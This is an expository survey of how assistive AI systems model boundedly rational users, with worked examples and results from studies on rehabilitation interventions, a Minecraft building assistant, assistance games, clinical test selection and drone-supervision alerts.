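*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for planning with a simplified user. A frictionful task takes effort over a long time and brings little immediate reward, such as exercises for an injured shoulder. The paper's simulated user plans perfectly, but may discount the future so steeply, or find the exercises so unpleasant, that the best plan is to skip them. The assistant can make the user discount the future less, for example by asking them to imagine having recovered, or reduce the burden of exercising, perhaps by awarding a badge. Either intervention carries a penalty, and its effect lasts for one step.

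The assistant plans with a user model called a chainworld. The user's whole situation is a position on a chain that runs from no progress to full recovery, plus a state for having given up. Exercising costs effort and may move the user one step forward. Skipping risks losing a step or giving up. If every session succeeds, the value of exercising all the way from $k$ steps before recovery is

$$V(k) = \gamma^k r_g + r_b\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

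where $r_g$ is the value of recovery, $r_b$ is the burden of one session (a negative number) and $\gamma$ is the user's discount factor. Take $r_g = 10$ and $r_b = -2$, and suppose that giving up is worth close to nothing.

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of exercising, γ = 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −3.1 |
| Value of exercising, γ = 0.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

A user with $\gamma = 0.5$ exercises unaided only when one step remains. If the assistant can raise $\gamma$ to 0.8, the user also exercises with two or three steps left, but not with four. The assistant should therefore intervene only at three or two steps. At four, intervening wouldn't change the user's decision, and at one, the user will exercise anyway. If interventions carry a large penalty, the assistant may wait until fewer are needed.

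Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for every chainworld user has this shape. An intervention that doesn't change what the user does adds a penalty and no benefit, so the best plan never includes it. They also prove the converse, that for any richer user whose best plan has the same shape, some chainworld leads to exactly the same interventions. An assistant that plans with that chainworld will therefore take the right actions even if the chainworld predicts the user's behaviour incorrectly.

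The proof covers several types of more realistic users. One becomes less likely to give up as recovery gets closer. Another makes progress in several respects at once, such as strength and daily activities, though the proof then requires all the shortest routes to recovery to be equally long. A third may quit abruptly for any of several reasons, including a new injury. The proof even covers a user on whom the interventions backfire, because the best plan is to leave them alone, as it would be if the interventions had no effect.

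The proof shows that a suitable chainworld exists, but not that an assistant would find it by fitting a chainworld to the user's behaviour, and for many errors no equivalence holds. Nofshin and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with 200 sampled users, each making 15 attempts at the task. They reported results only for users who could reach the goal with an ideal assistant. They compared the chainworld assistant with methods that learned from scratch or always gave the same intervention. The table shows the assistant's reward on the sixth attempt, where higher (less negative) is better. In the rows marked "varies", the user's true value changed at random at every step, by up to a tenth of a set range in the mild version and up to half of it in the severe one.

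| What the chainworld gets wrong | Mild: chainworld | Mild: best alternative | Severe: chainworld | Severe: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of recovery varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Cost of losing progress varies | −6.0 | −14.8 | −11.0 | −15.4 |
| Value of giving up varies | −8.1 | −15.2 | −13.4 | −14.6 |
| Chance of giving up varies | −5.0 | −14.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |
| Chance of giving up at the start varies | −5.8 | −14.8 | −5.8 | −14.4 |
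| Chance of losing progress varies | −5.1 | −14.8 | −5.2 | −13.4 |
| Chance of making progress varies | −5.8 | −15.2 | −19.4 | −17.9 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| User makes noisy choices | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Distance from giving up is wrong | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

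Mild errors were mostly harmless. The chainworld assistant had the highest average in ten of the twelve mild tests (the paper's text gives nine). Severe variation in the value of recovery, or in the chances of giving up or losing progress, also made little difference. But the assistant lost its advantage when the discount factor or the chance of making progress varied severely, or when choices were very noisy. When the burden varied, even an ideal assistant did badly, so the simplified model wasn't the main problem.

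Only an error about the distance to the goal made the chainworld clearly worse than the best alternative, even when the error was mild. The real user moved around a grid of 8 by 5 squares. In the mild version, the goal was one square away from where it would have to be for the chainworld to count progress correctly, and in the severe version it was four squares away. The assistant's plan depends on how many steps remain, so if it miscounts them, it will intervene in the wrong places. Misjudging how close the user was to giving up did less damage.

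"Harmless" here means that the chainworld still beat alternatives that had only a few attempts to learn from. One of the methods that started from scratch needed hundreds of attempts to do better than choosing at random. With that much data it might overtake a flawed chainworld, but few patients would stay that long. Nofshin and colleagues tested one error at a time and assumed that interventions don't wear off with repetition. They also say that nobody has verified the chainworld as a psychological model.

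### Eight models of a builder

*AssistanceZero* compares user models in a building game based on Minecraft. The user has a plan of a house that the assistant can't see, and both place and remove blocks. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant has to infer what it can about the plan from the user's moves.

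Two of the eight user models learned only from the points, one approximating a rational builder and the other a Boltzmann-rational one. Three imitative models learned from 18 sessions by five people: one from the half in which they built alone, one from the half in which they built with an experienced player, and one from all 18. The remaining three use piKL, which combines an imitative model with planning. It searches ahead for moves that will earn points, starting with those the imitative model rates as likely, and a single setting controls how far it departs from them.

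The table compares four of these models with people building alone. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's moves, so lower is better.

| | Cross-entropy | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Rational | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitative, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
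| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitative model typically gave a probability of about 0.15 to the move a person made, while the rational model gave about 0.001. The imitative model predicted single moves best but built much too slowly, because small errors led it into situations for which it had no examples. Adding planning corrected the pace but made its predictions slightly less accurate. The pace closely matched that of people partly because the researchers tried three values of the piKL setting and chose one that built about as fast as people.

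They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with every model, for 100 houses per pair. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how few moves the simulated user made. The assistants trained with the rational and Boltzmann-rational models did worst. A plausible reason is that these two simulated users finish over 95% of the house within five minutes, so an assistant trained only with one of them has little chance to learn what a slow builder needs.

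The assistant trained with the piKL model from all sessions reduced the same simulated user's moves from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. Sixteen human participants then each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order. They also needed significantly fewer moves with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper.

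The study with people included none of the other seven assistants, so it doesn't show that piKL is the best user model for helping people. The imitating assistant was trained by an entirely different method, so its low rating is little evidence about user models. The evidence for piKL over the rational models is its better predictions of people's moves and the tests with simulated users, three of which were themselves piKL models.

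### What this means for models with cognitive bounds

The poor results of the rational and Boltzmann-rational builders do not count against computational rationality, because neither model included human limits such as having to look back at the plan, hesitating over which wall to build next or losing track of a corner. Adding these limits would slow the simulated builder, but it is unknown whether the model would then predict people's moves as well as piKL does.

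The two approaches may also be closer than they look. De Peuter and Kaski start from a choice rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to

$$p(a)\,\exp\big(\beta\,u(a)\big),$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's utility and $p(a)$ is how likely the user is to take it before weighing it up. They cite theoretical work that derives this rule from bounded rationality, with a cost for processing information. piKL resembles the rule, with the imitative model supplying $p(a)$. On this reading, a piKL user is a planner for whom departing from habit takes effort. The habits come from records, though, and the model doesn't explain them.

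The building game also weakens the argument that computationally rational models are needed because imitative models fail once an assistant changes how people behave. The imitative model trained only on people building alone predicted people with a helper only slightly worse than people building alone, with cross-entropies of 2.15 and 2.11. The model trained on the assisted sessions reached 2.06 for people with a helper. However, eighteen sessions aren't much data, and a helper who adds blocks changes the task less than one who corrects the user's memory.

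Fewer studies test an assistant that has the wrong cognitive bound. De Peuter and Kaski compared their assistant for managing stock, which inferred each user's bias, with versions that assumed every user was optimistic about demand, every user was pessimistic, or nobody was biased. All three versions earned significantly less. This supports estimating a bound for each user, but even the less successful versions had the right general account of how users plan. De Peuter and Kaski say that their experiments covered errors in the reward function but not in the user model. Their users could also ignore bad advice, unlike those of Chan and colleagues, whose assistant decided which machine to play.

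An assistant can also be wrong about the form of a bound. Suppose the walk in the two-arm task takes nine steps, and the user remembers the cue after $k$ steps with probability $1/\sqrt{1+k}$. That is 0.71 after one step and 0.32 after nine. If the assistant assumes a constant forgetting rate and estimates it from one-step delays, it expects the user to remember after nine steps with probability $0.71^9$, or about 0.04. It therefore estimates the user's chance of choosing the correct arm without help as 0.52, when the actual chance is 0.66.

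Nofshin and colleagues' idea of equivalence shows when this error matters. Suppose an action hint guarantees success at a penalty of $c$, so it is worth $1 - c$. Under either account of forgetting, the hint is best if $c$ is below 0.34 and silence is best if $c$ is above 0.48. Between these values, the assistant gives hints that aren't worth their penalty and loses up to 0.14 each time. The wrong form of forgetting is therefore harmless for most values of $c$, even though its prediction for nine steps is badly off.

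None of these studies tests a mistake of this kind, with people or in simulation. They also mostly leave out assistants that keep estimating a bound using a model of the wrong form, as an assistant with a particle filter would. The closest is Nofshin and colleagues' assistant, which re-estimates its user's discount factor and burden. Carroll and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues in a cup-stacking study with ten participants, compared assistants that made different assumptions about their human partner, but neither study varied a limit such as memory.

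A direct test would give the same people three assistants for the T-maze: one that assumes perfect memory, one that assumes a constant forgetting rate and one that assumes slower forgetting over long delays. People rarely forget a ball within ten steps, so the experimenters would have to give them something else to remember on the way.

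## Users who learn from, teach or reason about the assistant

A user who fits the assistant's user model at first may stop fitting it because of the help they get. In a variant of the two-arm task, the user decides how carefully to study the cue. After one look, they remember it at the junction with probability 0.2. A second look raises this to 0.7 but carries an effort penalty of 0.1. The assistant can stay silent or give an action hint, which carries a penalty of 0.2 and always gets a user who has forgotten the cue to the correct arm. The table gives the average return for each combination of user and assistant choices (the numbers are invented).

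| | Silence | Action hint |
|---|---|---|
| User looks once | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| User looks twice | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A user who has practised alone looks twice. An assistant that treats this habit as fixed expects a return of 0.75 from staying silent and 0.70 from giving a hint, so it stays silent. If it gave the hint every time, the user would learn that the second look is wasted effort, and the return would rise to 0.80. The assistant can't discover this by planning, because in its transition function the user looks twice whatever the assistant does.

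If the penalty for the hint is 0.3, the hint column becomes 0.70 and 0.60, and the assistant can get stuck giving hints instead. An assistant that has always given hints works with a user who looks once, and for that user a hint is better than silence. Its records are accurate, but they don't include the 0.75 that silence would earn once the user had gone back to looking twice.

In both cases, the assistant's transition function goes out of date when the assistant changes its plan and the user notices.

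### Calculating the user's policy again

Howes and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a cooperative agent could predict how people will adapt by calculating policies that are approximately optimal within human-like limits. A designer can repeat the calculation for each new assistant, as the typing researchers did for autocorrect. In the table above, the best policy for a user who faces constant hints is to look once, so repeating the calculation predicts the change of habit before anyone has observed it.

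This prediction assumes that the user knows what the assistant will do. Suppose they expect a hint with probability $q$. One look then leads to the correct arm with probability $q + 0.6(1-q)$, and two looks with probability $q + 0.85(1-q)$. The second look is worth its effort only if

$$0.25\,(1-q) > 0.1,$$

or if $q$ is below 0.6. A user who starts with no opinion and estimates $q$ from experience (by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary hint and one imaginary silence to the count) will stop taking the second look after a single hint. A user who has already been through eight silent attempts will need 13 hints in a row. These two users have the same memory and the same assistant, but for a dozen attempts they behave differently.

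The designer has to model what the user believes about the assistant and how they revise that belief. In the formal definition of a computationally rational user, this part of the model belongs in the distribution of environments to which the user has adapted. Someone on their first day with an assistant has adapted to a world without it, so a policy recalculated for a world with the assistant may not describe them until months later. If the assistant is also learning about the user, the user may come to expect that, and the user model must then include a model of the assistant.

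### Levels of user model

*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) classifies user models by how far the user can adapt to the system.

| Level | The user in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaves in a way the designer has fixed | A computationally rational model trained in advance |
| 2 | Reacts passively, but the system learns their tastes or goals | Film recommendations based on ratings |
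| 3 | Plans, and treats the system as unchanging | Inferring someone's goal from the route they take |
| 4 | Plans, and has a model of a system that learns about them | Someone who answers a question in a way that steers the next one |

A detailed user model can still be on level 1. A simulated typist with realistic eyes, fingers and memory is on this level if its policy was fixed before it interacted with the assistant. The forgetful maze user is also close to level 1, although the assistant learns their forgetting rate. Çelikok and colleagues place most existing work on the first two levels and say that the appropriate level depends on the application.

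Level 4 leads to a regress. The assistant models a user who models the assistant, and that modelled assistant has its own user model, which may contain yet another assistant. The designer has to choose the depth at which this nesting stops.

### Stopping after a few steps

One option is to limit how deeply the agents reason about each other. In an interactive POMDP, an agent is uncertain about both the state of the world and the other agent's model of the situation, and it uses its belief about that model to predict what the other agent will do. The designer defines the agents in levels, starting with one that doesn't reason about any other agent. Çelikok and colleagues describe the computation these agents need as a large challenge.

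Peltola, Celikok and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, made the problem manageable by choosing a small task and stopping early. Their system tries to find a word that the user has in mind by asking whether other words are relevant to it. Suppose the word is "piano" and the system asks about "carpenter". A literal user says no. A user who steers might say yes, if they expect the next question to be about something made of wood. Peltola and colleagues give the steering user the policy

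$$p(a) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_k P(k \mid a)\, r(k)\Big),$$

where $a$ is the answer, $P(k \mid a)$ is the probability the user gives to word $k$ coming next after that answer, and $r(k)$ is how relevant $k$ is to the target. The relevance of the word in the current question doesn't appear in the formula. The regress ends here because the user imagines a naive system that takes every answer literally.

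In simulations, steering users did slightly better than literal users with a naive system when few words were relevant. Steering users did much better with a system that modelled users as steering, but literal users did markedly worse with that system than with a naive one. Peltola and colleagues therefore mixed the two user models, with a weight that the system learns from the answers. The mixture did about as well as the model that matched the user, for both kinds of simulated user.

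Ten university researchers then played the game with 20 target words and up to 15 questions for each. The system with the mixture found relevant words faster than the naive one, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. (Çelikok and colleagues describe this experiment as a test of the steering model alone.) Participants had rated the words' relevance beforehand. When Peltola and colleagues replaced the live answers with these ratings, the results were worse, so people evidently changed their answers during the game. Peltola and colleagues say they can't tell whether the mixture helped because people had a useful mental model of the system.

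### Solving for both policies

An assistance game, introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, deals with the regress by solving for the user's and the assistant's policies together. The user knows the goal, the assistant doesn't, and both receive the same reward. The solution is the pair of policies with the highest average reward, and it can include teaching. For example, the user may take a slightly slower route because it makes their destination obvious.

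The game reduces to a POMDP, but each action includes a rule for what the user would do under every possible goal. With four user actions and five goals there are $4^5$ = 1,024 such rules, and with ten goals there are over a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the complexity by an exponential factor without losing optimality. The method relies on the user having full information.

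A forgetful user doesn't have full information, so if they no longer remember which object was in the maze, they can't teach it to the assistant. To teach well, the user also has to keep track of what the assistant believes, which is hard even with a perfect memory and harder without one. Cognitive bounds therefore remove part of what makes assistance games easier to solve. Real users also may not follow their part of the solution, because they haven't been shown it.

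Joint training produces a pair of policies without either agent reasoning about the other. Langerak and colleagues used it for their virtual reality toolbar and gave the simulated user and the toolbar the same reward. Each learner faced an environment that kept changing, so they made the task harder gradually.

The toolbar had three slots for 15 items. The 12 participants averaged 4.2 clicks per task with it, compared with 6.2 on a fixed menu. But their task times didn't differ significantly (12.8 seconds with the toolbar and 12.6 with the menu). Langerak and colleagues suggest that people had learned where things were on the fixed menu, and their simulated user has no such familiarity. If this is right, the simulated user had adapted to the assistant but lacked an advantage that people have with a fixed menu and lose with the assistant.

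### One round of best responses

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) identified a class of assistance games in which the regress can stop early without loss. In its example, a user and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are in place, and each player will add one. The user wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

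Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting the tall shape, but the user wants the wide one and puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that users act as though they were alone, it expects someone who wants the wide shape to always do this, and someone who wants the tall shape to do it half the time, because the order doesn't matter. Its probability for the wide shape rises from 0.2 to only 0.33, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. Starting on top wouldn't have helped the user either. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, the user cannot get it.

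Lazarski and Fisac add one round of reasoning:

1. The robot imagines a user who acts as though alone.
2. It imagines a literal robot that interprets moves on that assumption.
3. It imagines a teaching user who chooses the best move given how the literal robot would respond.
4. It interprets the real user's move as the teaching user's.

If the literal robot follows a softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 1, a teaching user who wants the tall shape can expect 1.32 points from starting at the side and 1.76 from starting on top, because a block on top leaves the robot with no uncertainty about which shape the user wants. A user who wants the wide shape can expect 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. The user therefore starts at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one, so the position of the first block signals the intended shape without prior agreement.

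The user's choices signal the intended shape less clearly when they are less consistent. If the teaching user's inverse temperature is 10, a block at the side raises the robot's probability for the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.95. If it is 1, the probability rises only to 0.31 and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if the players are fully rational, every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. They tested the method on the block example, without participants.

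Assuming that the user is teaching can do harm if they aren't. Suppose 80% of users want the tall shape, as the robot believes, but users act as though they were alone. Half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, which the robot will interpret as "wide", so it will build the wrong shape for 40% of all users. The literal robot fails only the 20% who want the wide shape. Peltola and colleagues' simulations showed the same kind of harm when a literal user worked with a system that assumed the user was steering it. Lazarski and Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do. This is true for users who discover the convention, since they can then get either shape, but a forgetful user has to remember the convention as well as the goal.

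### Users whose judgement changes

Advice can change a user who never thinks about the assistant at all. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection from tests that an algorithm selects. Each test $i$ has a true weight $a_i$, and the doctor gives it the weight $h_i$. If the doctor is right about the average risk and the tests are independent and on a common scale, the expected squared error is

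$$\sum_{i \text{ not shown}} a_i^2 + \sum_{i \text{ shown}} (a_i - h_i)^2.$$

The error grows with how informative each missing test is and how badly the doctor misreads each test they see.

In one of their examples, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. With no tests, the error is 0.14. With all three, it is 0.2525, because the doctor relies far too heavily on the first. The best selection for a single patient is the second and third tests, with an error of 0.0925. An algorithm that ignored how the doctor weights the tests would recommend all three, making the diagnosis less accurate than it would be with no tests.

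Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If they see all three tests every time, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. If they never see the first test, the error settles at 0.09 per patient. From the third patient onwards, the cumulative error is lower with all three tests. Slower learning delays this benefit. If each use removes a fifth of the doctor's mistake about a test, including the first test makes the diagnosis worse for the first three patients, but the cumulative error is lower by the eighth.

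An accurate first estimate of the doctor can therefore become wrong. Suppose the algorithm correctly estimates that the doctor gives the first test a weight of 0.8. The hospital then happens to run all three tests on one patient, and the doctor learns from this. If the algorithm keeps its old estimate, it will keep leaving out the first test, and the error will be 0.09 on every patient when it could be zero. The doctor's use of the other two tests won't reveal the change.

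Noti and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal plan in which the algorithm shows the doctor the same set of tests at every step. That set is more informative when the designer cares more about later patients or when the doctor learns faster. They also find that errors in the algorithm's estimates do limited damage. An estimate has to be far off to change the choice between tests of very different value, and a wrong choice between tests of similar value makes little difference.

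A single-agent planner can handle this kind of user because the doctor's beliefs change by a known rule. Noti and colleagues optimistically assume that the doctor's weights always move towards the truth with use, but real doctors may get late or misleading feedback. The results are mathematical, and no doctors took part.

### An assistant that leaves things unsaid

People leave out what they expect a listener to know. An assistant that did the same would save time only if users could infer what it left out. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study with 114 people who supervised four delivery drones on a screen.

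The screen showed six readings for each drone, such as battery level and altitude, and the 24 numbers changed every 2.25 seconds. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four readings became critical and participants had to click on them. No colour or flashing marked a critical number, so participants had to read it or rely on a voice assistant. Each participant completed 20 scenes. A briefing covered about 75% of the coming problems before ten of the scenes and about 30% before the other ten.

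For 56 participants, the assistant announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, until its speaking time ran out, and then only beeped. For the other 58, a planner with access to the briefing's contents chose which problems to mention, when, and how explicitly, with practically the same amount of speaking time. If two drones might have a weak battery and the briefing had warned of one, "battery low" could be enough.

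The planner's listener model comes from a theory of communication called the Rational Speech Act framework. A listener who hears an utterance $u$ works out which problem $p$ it refers to by

$$L(p \mid u) \propto S(u \mid p)\, P(p),$$

where $P(p)$ is what they already expected and $S(u \mid p)$ is how likely the speaker would be to say $u$ about $p$. The speaker weighs $\log L(p \mid u)$ against the cost of the utterance. Suppose that naming the drone adds 0.3 to the cost. A briefed listener who is 90% sure which drone "battery low" refers to loses only 0.11 in log probability, so the short alert is better. A listener torn between two drones loses 0.69 and should get the full one. The planner extends this to a series of alerts, where a long one delays the next.

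This listener is a Bayesian reasoner, so it is similar to the computationally rational user, but the model doesn't derive people's behaviour from the best policy under a set of cognitive bounds.

| | Planner | Full alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected, good briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems detected, poor briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Unbriefed problems the assistant mentioned | 94.1% | 38.3% |
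| Scenes in which people rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The overall difference in detection was significant, and people with the planner weren't simply clicking more. In poorly briefed scenes, they also responded about half a second sooner. In well-briefed scenes, neither detection nor speed differed significantly.

Earlier simulations had instead predicted that the listeners who knew most would gain most, because they could complete the shortest alerts. The planner's choice of which problems to mention probably explains much of the result with people. The assistant that gave full alerts ran out of speaking time and mentioned none of the problems that arose last, while the planner mentioned 83% of them. Its alerts about these problems helped most when the briefing hadn't covered them. Well-briefed people already detected most problems with full alerts, so they had less to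 gain.

People understood the incomplete alerts well. Their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with an expected 29.0% for someone who relied on the words alone. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem that fitted the alert in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for the planner's full alerts. This measure is generous because an alert that fitted several problems counted as understood if people found any of them. When an alert fitted two critical readings, people caught both 70% of the time.

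People took about 0.6 seconds longer after a short alert ended than after a full one, because they had to work out the missing part. But the short alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average and the full ones 2.8, so people still understood the short alerts correctly about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

Ratings of the planner held steady over the session, while ratings of the other assistant declined. People did not report significantly more mental effort or frustration with the planner. One participant enjoyed giving answers, while another felt that partial answers "slowed me down". People's beliefs about the scene afterwards were no more accurate overall with the planner, so this kind of assistant may help someone act without helping them remember what happened.

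The planner chose the problems, timing and wording together, so the study can't show how much the shorter wording contributed, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. The planner also had an accurate record of each briefing. An assistant in a real control room would have to infer what the operator had noticed and still remembered, and would leave out the wrong things when it was mistaken.

It is also unclear how much people reasoned about the assistant. Someone who heard "battery low" could pick the battery they had been warned about without asking why the assistant hadn't named the drone. They would then be using $P(p)$ in the formula and ignoring $S(u \mid p)$. Readings that people had expected to become critical had 58% higher odds of getting the first click, so people used what they knew, but they could have done this without a model of the speaker.

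Whether people fill gaps in a message may depend on who they think wrote it. Das and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Alexandra Mayn, Jia Loy and Vera Demberg in which people read the same ambiguous message, but some were told it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from an adult. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it inferred less beyond its literal meaning, even though people rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate this way highly. In the drone study, participants knew that the assistant was an AI and still filled the gaps. Das and colleagues point out that their cover story presented the task as teamwork, with a mission control that gave the assistant and the participant the same briefing. A listener model that includes only what the user knows about the drones would predict no difference between the two groups in the ChatGPT study. To predict the difference, it would also need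 to include what the user believes about the speaker.
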